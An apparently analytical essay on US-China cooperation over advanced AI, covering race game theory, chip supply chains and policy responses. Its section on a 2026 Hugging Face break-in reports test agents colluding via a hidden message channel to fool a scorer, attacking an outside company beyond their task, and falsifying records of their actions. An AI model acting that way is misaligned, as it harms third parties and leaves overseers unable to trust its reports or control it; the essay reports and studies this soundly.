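# International cooperation on the long-run future of intelligence: steps for the next five to ten years

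## What would states be cooperating on?

Governments already cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) by funding joint research, negotiating trade rules and agreeing on technical standards. Cooperation on AI systems that would outperform people at most tasks is newer and harder. No treaty settles who may build such systems, how fast they may build them, or what role people would keep afterwards. Diplomats, scientists and policy researchers have proposed steps toward agreement that states could take between about 2027 and 2036.

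Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count changes every few months. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. Many authors also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work.

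Researchers still use "superintelligence" in its narrower sense, but since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general. President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the new name. But the Chinese State Council's English text uses "AI" where the White House's uses "SI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

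### The race and the destination

States could cooperate on managing the race to build powerful AI. Several countries and the companies in them are trying to get ahead of one another, and haste makes some disasters more likely. A developer may release a system that fails in a way nobody tested for. Criminals or terrorists may misuse a system. People may lose control of one that acts on its own. Governments may also go to war over AI, either by mistaking an accident for an attack or by striking a rival that seems about to win. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, discusses most of these dangers in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), including easier access to biological weapons and a higher chance of nuclear war. He argues that no responsible country wants such a catastrophe, and that a shared sense of threat may be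 enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate.

States could also cooperate on deciding what long-run future of intelligence to aim for, meaning which kinds of minds, human, enhanced or artificial, will exist over the coming decades and centuries, and who decides. The questions include whether anyone should create artificial minds with interests of their own, whether people may alter their own brains to keep up, and which decisions must stay in human hands and for how long. Daniel Faggella, who hosts the interview series The Trajectory, asks researchers and policymakers what path intelligence should take beyond humanity. Self-preservation is a weaker guide to these questions than to preventing a system from running out of control, which would harm every government. Governments, and the people they govern, can sincerely want different things from a future in which nothing goes wrong.

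One proposal shows how different the two subjects are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing toward superintelligence. If both countries signed and kept it, and twenty years passed without an accident or a war, the treaty would have completely succeeded in managing the race. The parties would have gained time, but they would still have to decide when creating a superintelligence stops being premature, what sort of minds anyone may then build, and whose consent counts.

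Agreement on a long-run goal would not remove the dangers of the race either. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) compares the contest over AGI to passengers fighting for a steering wheel, who can crash the car long before it arrives anywhere. Passengers who all want to go to the same town can still crash if each insists on driving.

People often merge the two subjects, which can itself feed the race. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the countries hosting the data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it contains, and concludes that democracies should pull ahead. A belief about the long-run future has become a reason to go faster, and the Chinese government could use the same reasoning to justify pulling ahead itself. If the winner of the race also decides the future for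 everyone, accepting a limit looks like giving up a say in that future. A credible promise that the loser would have some say would plausibly make limits easier to accept, though nobody has tested this.

### Who controls what

The United States and China develop most frontier AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares in a market, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal rivals. When frontier models are grouped by the developer's country, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the later figure is based on only 23 models released through July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample and American organisations released 68. These counts do not measure the models' quality.

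The United States and China are much less equal in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10% in China.

Neither country makes its most advanced chips alone. The supply chain runs through a few firms and places, and the states where they sit could slow or cut off everyone downstream. Akimitsu's figures for the main steps are these:

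| Step | Who holds it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | 100% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | TSMC, in Taiwan | about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 100% together |
| AI accelerators, the finished processors | Nvidia (US) | about 86% |
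| Gallium, a metal used in semiconductors | China | 99% |

The last row matters because it lists a chokepoint that China itself controls. Akimitsu recounts that China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

Middle powers are states, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, that lack a leading AI industry but have influence through diplomacy, markets, research or the chip supply chain. Most have very little compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI chip cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. By their estimate, all of Europe's big publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic.

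Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four ways for middle powers to gain more control, including specialising in one part of the supply chain. The London research institute cites ASML as an example of what a country can gain by making itself indispensable in one area. Other states align with a larger power. Pax Silica, a supply-chain group that the United States convened, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Brookings, a Washington think tank, sees this as a sign that middle powers fall back on American frameworks when they have built none of their own.

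Companies make most of the AI systems that governments would be bargaining over. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the biggest American technology firms would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US national output. Governments have limited access to the resulting systems. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes an American executive order that asks developers to let government agencies test new models for 30 days before release, but developers may decline. An American negotiator would therefore need the companies' consent or a new law to keep a promise to another state about unreleased models. Several governments have an AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

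The United Nations can convene states and give a hearing to those that would have no seat at a meeting between Washington and Beijing, but it owns no chips and trains no models. The General Assembly has set up an Independent Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Security Council has discussed AI's implications for peace and security. Greminger, in his GCSP article, calls international efforts so far "mostly disjointed and reactive". The UN's wide membership probably matters more for decisions about the long-run future of intelligence than for managing the AI race. Two governments could reduce the danger of a race between themselves, but they would have a poor claim to choose the future of human and artificial minds for everyone else.

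### How capable AI is in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169. Bogaart and colleagues also report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a sealed test environment, without human help and for about $1,000 each. Current systems still fall short of superintelligence. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch tested whether AI could replace its staff by giving six models eleven realistic tasks from their work, and concluded "not yet".

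GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it, whereas companies keep the parameters of closed models private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates it at six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these figures compare released models, and laboratories may hold stronger ones in private. Even so, an agreement that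 bound only the makers of the best closed models would leave others free to publish models of comparable ability within months.

### From talks to joint institutions

Proposals for cooperation differ most in how much freedom a government would have to give up. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts the proposed international bodies into seven models, including ones for building scientific consensus, coordinating policy and enforcing restrictions. The steps below are ranked roughly by how much a state would have to commit to.

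1. Talks commit nobody to anything. Official dialogue, or Track 1, takes place between governments. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, takes place between experts without official authority, who can try out ideas that a minister could not afford to raise. The US-China dialogue that Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September is Track 1.

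2. Notification obliges a state to tell others about certain events, such as a serious accident or a very large training run. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions a channel for AI incidents, which the two governments were still developing in November. A notification or a hotline is a typical confidence-building measure: a small step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities.

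3. Shared research puts scientists from rival countries to work on the same safety problem. Each government has to decide what its own people may reveal, because a method for making a model safer can also help to make it more capable. A modest version is to swap testing methods, which Washington and Beijing also plan to do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

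4. Common standards commit states to the same definitions, tests or safeguards, which each then applies at home. Greminger's GCSP article backs a proposal of this kind, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk with shared definitions of the worst dangers, minimum safeguards and a collective response. Unless the parties add inspections, each government judges its own compliance.

5. Verified limits put a ceiling on something, for instance the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and let others check. Verification is the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It has to work fast enough to deter breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement in order to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would be the first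 members of a governing council, and each would also run its own independent checks on the other.

6. Joint institutions take over decisions, or even the development of AI, from individual states. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares such a project with one run by the US government alone. The international version would be more legitimate and would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely, because no single country would hold all the power. It would also be more bureaucratic, and could fall behind competitors as a result.

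Forms of cooperation nearer the top of the ranking depend more on willingness, meaning a government's readiness to accept a limit on its own AI development if others accept it too. A government can join talks without any willingness. States do not have to act in the order of the ranking. Two governments could agree on a verified limit without ever having done research together, and a joint institution might only publish reports.

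States could cooperate on the long-run future of intelligence by holding talks about it, sharing research on whether artificial minds can have interests, or adopting a common standard on which decisions must stay with people. The American and Chinese announcements of September 2026 cover risks, benefits and incidents, but not these matters.

### Why the next five to ten years

International institutions take years to build, and the means of checking compliance often take longer. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and its standard inspection agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in the early 1970s. An AI agreement with verified limits would need inspectors, technical methods and rules for protecting secrets, and states would have to develop and test most of these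 before relying on them.

The leaders of several AI companies expect superintelligence within about the same span. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that it might be "a few thousand days" away, which points to the early 2030s. Company leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and Altman added that it could take longer. But if he is even roughly right, a verification system that took as long to build as the nuclear one would be ready too late. States that want the option of verified limits would then have to start the technical work before agreeing to any limits.

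## Why do states race when they fear the same danger?

Two governments can both believe that a race to build powerful AI is dangerous, both prefer that nobody race, and still race. A simple game shows how. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Each gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains a lead and gets 5, and the other gets 0. The numbers are illustrative.

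A state that races gets a payoff of 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose each state believes that racing, by one state or both, carries a 30% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. The payoff from racing alone falls to 3.5, which is 70% of 5, and the payoff when both race falls to 1.4. Each state now does better to hold back if its rival does, but it should still race if its rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3.5*p* + 1.4(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is at least about 74%.

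Finally, suppose a state can detect cheating early enough to restart its own programme before it falls far behind. Restraining alone is then worth 1 instead of 0, and the required trust falls to about 44%.

| Situation | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Trust needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 30% chance of disaster | 4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 74% |
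| The same, with early detection | 4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 44% |

### What could change the choice

Whether a state races or holds back depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is, how much it trusts its rival, how soon it would notice cheating, and how large the gains from restraint are and who gets them.

Trust and inspections can persuade a state to restrain itself only if it thinks disaster is likely enough. If it puts the chance below 20%, racing alone is still worth more than 4, and restraint is the worse choice even with complete trust in the rival. At 50%, the state needs only 40% trust for restraint to be the better choice. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said of military AI that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not quite pursue the goals people intend. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as one of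 many American officials who talk this way. In the game, a government that holds this view has no reason to restrain itself, however good the inspections are.

Detection can partly replace trust. If a state could catch cheating early enough that restraining alone was worth 1.4, the same as when both race, it would need no trust. Detection would probably also make cheating less profitable, as would a credible threat to sabotage the cheater's data centres, but the table doesn't include these effects.

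Larger gains from restraint help too, but both states have to receive them. With a 30% danger and no early detection, raising the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 5 for each state cuts the required trust from 74% to 48%. If the two states instead divide the original total of 8 so that one gets 5 and the other 3, the second will prefer to race however much it trusts the first, because racing alone is worth 3.5 to it.

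### The security dilemma

States have faced this problem with other technologies. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. No authority above the states could guarantee that Britain would not use its navy this way.

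Jervis distinguishes the Prisoner's Dilemma from the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, all the hunters would rather share a stag, but each will chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. The 30% danger turns the game above from a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, so much depends on how badly a state suffers if it restrains itself alone. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

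He also quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway toward the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compares the results if Britain builds, if Russia builds and if both build, and recommends building. It omits the case in which neither builds.

The security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes this hard, since a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair the software or break into it. Reassuring a rival is sensible if the rival is insecure, but it can be disastrous if the rival is an aggressor. In Jervis's account, British leaders in the 1930s made this mistake with Hitler, whom they treated as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

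Rivals cooperate more easily if they expect to meet again. Suppose the two states play the original game, without the danger, repeatedly, and each will race forever once the other cheats. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so restraint is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), list the conditions that help rivals cooperate: common interests, a long "shadow of the future" and a small number of players. Jervis adds that states can break one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm.

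Concern for reputation leads states to cooperate only if they expect to deal with each other again. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest for good has little reason to protect its reputation.

### A model of cutting corners

States can also race to varying degrees by spending less on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

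Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *μ* is the maximum capability and *e* is the enmity between teams. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, also capped at 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

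For *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in the top two rows, because a team that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Cutting corners gains a team less when it doesn't know where it stands. But if enmity is low and capability matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own position.

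The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another, so its result need not contradict the case for detection. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that harms both firms becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens. If the firms can hide new capabilities for a while, slowing down together is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

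Secrecy may help when rivals are bound to race anyway, but it hurts when they are trying to hold back. Learning that a rival is close behind tempts the leading state to hurry, while a state can more safely keep its promise if it knows its rival is doing the same. Ideally, monitoring an agreement would show whether each state is complying without revealing too much about how close the rivals are.

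### When one side leads

A lead gives a competitor room to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead. When firms hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the risk is high enough, it is no longer stable for both firms to always race, even though they care only about their own profits. If the risk is moderate, racing and holding back are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

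Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, studied two states that each choose to race, with a 15% chance of disaster if the racer wins, or to pause for safety. They found four possible situations:

- Both pause whatever the other does, because they fear disaster so much.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
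- The leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

When two equal rivals compete for a winner-takes-all prize and there is little uncertainty about who would win, the formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For each state to pause even while the other races, a disaster has to be about 8.9 times as bad. If the loser would still get 30% of the value of a win, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Promising the loser a share therefore makes restraint easier even if neither state's fear of disaster changes.

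*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a shared catastrophe does not affect a state's choice, because a state that waits is just as exposed to its rival's failure. The first game supports this only in part. If the disaster is worth −10 instead of 0, and its chance stays at 30% whether one state races or both do, racing is still better by exactly 1.4 against a rival that races. But against a rival that restrains, restraint is now better by 3.5 instead of 0.5, and the required trust falls from 74% to 29%. Fear of a common disaster does not persuade a state to stop alone, but it makes stopping together much more attractive. Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion about stopping alone because their leader can pause and still win safely.

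The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants to keep the US lead over China, which he described as "trailing substantially" in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* In these race models, a country with a large lead has a reason to give up some of it for safety. But a pause uses up the lead, and the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind.

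### Is there a race at all?

All of this assumes that both sides want to reach AGI first. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* summarises the view in Washington that the two countries are in a decisive race to AGI, that the winner gets a permanent advantage, and that the rational course is to accelerate while denying China chips. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks this account is incomplete.

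In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national goal, and that the government is instead pushing the use of AI across the economy. They see no sign of a state crash programme. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use China to justify it.

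Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) adds that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan released in March mentions only exploring paths toward it. China's government has not centralised compute either. The article's author also writes with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two pieces are not independent.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues recount that critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes a middle position. Kyle Chan, who wrote it, told Transformer that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical machines.

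The critics are probably right that, in 2025 and early 2026, Beijing was not running the state race to AGI that Washington described. But there is still a danger, because Chinese companies are close behind whatever their government intends, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a close rival is what leads the front-runner to cut corners. Governments can also change their minds, and, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors.

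Mistaken talk of a race can also bring one about. An American government that thinks China is 20% likely to restrain itself will race in the first game, even if China would have held back. China then has good reason to expect the United States to race. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race creates a security dilemma in this way. Transformer gives a small example from a meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the American AI plan had made it harder for people in China to argue for safeguards.

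Arbel and Tokson also argue that the race has no finish line. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, mostly secret, but DeepSeek released a rival four months later. If leads are this short, the contest has many rounds, and cooperation is easier than in a single-round game. They concede that some leads last, as in stealth aircraft and chip-making machines. An AI that speeds up its own improvement could also create a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns to prevent that, but a government that doubts this forecast will still see a finish line.

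### Who is the player?

A government's choice in the game represents decisions that many people make. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that countries guide what their companies do, but acknowledge that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races, each with its own incentives.

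If the real competitors are five companies, the bottom row of the second table is a better guide than the top one, and an understanding between two governments leaves most of the rivalry in place. The companies also want different things. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a campaign that opposed a Californian bill on safety testing and warned that it would let China take the lead.

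Sometimes companies are more cautious than officials. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, and that critics suspected the proposal was meant to protect established firms from competition. But a company that counts only its own lost profits will accept more risk than a government that counts every citizen's losses.

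Governments are also divided internally. Roussel and colleagues mention the American election cycle. A party that has to win within four years may reject a limit that would benefit the country over twenty. In China, economic planners who treat AI like electricity work alongside company founders who want AGI. A foreign government trying to estimate *p* therefore has to guess which group will prevail and whether it will still be in charge when the agreement is tested.

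## What makes a government more willing to accept limits?

People who want limits on AI have hoped governments would accept them in response to frightening accidents, pressure from experts and voters, crisis simulations for officials, or requests from AI companies. In the race game, each of these would work only if it made a government see racing as more dangerous, trust its rival more, or expect more benefit from restraint. Much of the evidence dates from 2026.

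### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

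On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, and it accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. Many of those agents looked for ways to cheat and found a channel where they could leave each other messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

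Most of this traffic was about how to fool the program that scored the test. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although the agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

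The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine a later break-in to OpenAI's systems. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. If that became common, investigators could no longer rely on such records after an accident.

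The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but governments could no longer treat the danger of agents escaping their developer's control as purely theoretical. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last.

### What governments did afterwards

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require major developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down powerful systems, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026). A news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office adds that the Commerce Department would accredit outside auditors. Another representative, Jay Obernolte, said the break-in showed that the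 American body that tests frontier models needs adequate resources. A White House official agreed that more resources would help but said hiring was difficult, according to Whitford (2026), in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*.

A second bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, followed in September. It would have a federal agency write standards for securing AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) still described Washington as slow to respond. Congress had not yet defined what counts as an AI incident or who should investigate one. The framework that the White House showed companies in August contained no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). IAPS, a Washington think tank, judges in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably also fell below the reporting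 thresholds in state laws in California, Illinois and New York. The public had to rely mostly on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

The White House preferred voluntary commitments, which the main developers accepted in September. Its AI task force has since said that companies should have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines.

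The American government had begun to change course months before the incident, so it is hard to say how much of this the incident caused. In April, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit security flaws (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). In May, shared alarm over Mythos led American and Chinese officials to discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* links an executive order of 2 June to the same worry about cyberattacks. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to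 Licensing*, 2026).

The US-China talks in September have a similar history. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start a dialogue, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) appeared on the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The incident may have given the two governments more to discuss, but it cannot have been why they decided to talk.

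The incident did not make the White House willing to accept international limits either. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on the incident in July. In September he told the UN Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

### The Chernobyl precedent

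The Chernobyl nuclear accident led to a treaty within five months. A reactor at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. On 26 September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires its members to tell others promptly about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. It entered into force a month later.

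Negotiators could work this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in January 1985. The convention also required little of states. It put no limit on reactors and let states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994, and even that relies on governments to regulate their own plants and review each other's reports.

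An AI accident might well produce a similar duty to notify, and the incident channel that the United States and China are developing is a step toward one. But the Soviet Union could not hide Chernobyl for long, because radiation drifted over other countries, which could measure it. Hugging Face could likewise detect intruders in its own systems. If agents got out of control inside a developer's private network, a foreign government might have nothing to detect. A notification rule for AI would therefore depend more on honesty than the nuclear one does.

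Chernobyl was also a far greater shock than the Hugging Face break-in. Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. We can't infer from the weak response to the break-in how governments would respond to an AI accident on that scale.

### Would a larger crisis help?

Chatham House argued before the July incident that substantive, lasting AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing clearly hurts politicians more than coordinating would. The United States sees no reason to bind its leading companies by treaty, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model parameters. International institutions have little enforcement power, and regulators have little money. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

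Alarm over what Mythos could do was enough to start talks between Washington and Beijing without an accident. But talks don't bind either government, so they don't refute Chatham House's claim about durable governance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better counterexample, because states agreed to a complete ban without first suffering a biological disaster. Yet the convention had no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large weapons programme, so it supports Chatham House's view about as much as it undermines it.

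The argument is weaker on what happens after the crisis. A disaster would make it politically harder to do nothing, but China would still want to protect its model parameters, and inspectors would still lack methods for checking a data centre. Chatham House observes that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, so after an accident each side could blame the other or suspect a cover-up. Frightened governments would most likely adopt whatever experts had already prepared, as they did in 1986.

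A crisis can also speed up a race. The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, shocked American leaders, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the Soviet Union also built up its long-range missiles so that it would not have to back down again.

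In the race game, the same event can make a government both more and less willing to accept restraint. If the event raises the government's estimate of the danger from 30% to 50%, the trust it needs in its rival to choose restraint falls from 74% to 40%. But if the event also convinces the government that racing alone without a disaster would be worth 8 instead of 5, racing alone at a 50% danger is worth 4, the same as mutual restraint. Restraint is then never the better choice, and is equally good only if the government trusts its rival completely.

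News about a dangerous AI system tends to draw attention to both its danger and its capability. Fortune (2026) pointed out that when a company admits that its model hacked another firm, it is also bragging about how capable the model is. Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, after safeguards on the American models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) saw this as a reason for cooperation, concluding that treating the two countries' AI as a zero-sum contest could harm American security. An official who wants to go faster could just as easily conclude that American models need fewer safeguards.

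Asking for talks doesn't necessarily build trust. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted the September summit because it feared China was gaining an advantage. A government that reads its rival's caution as weakness may decide to press on.

### Experts, legislators and voters

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and if the public strongly supports doing so. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Requiring public support means people could refuse a superintelligence even if scientists had found it safe,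 so the statement addresses the long-run future of intelligence as well as the race to build it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted the ban.

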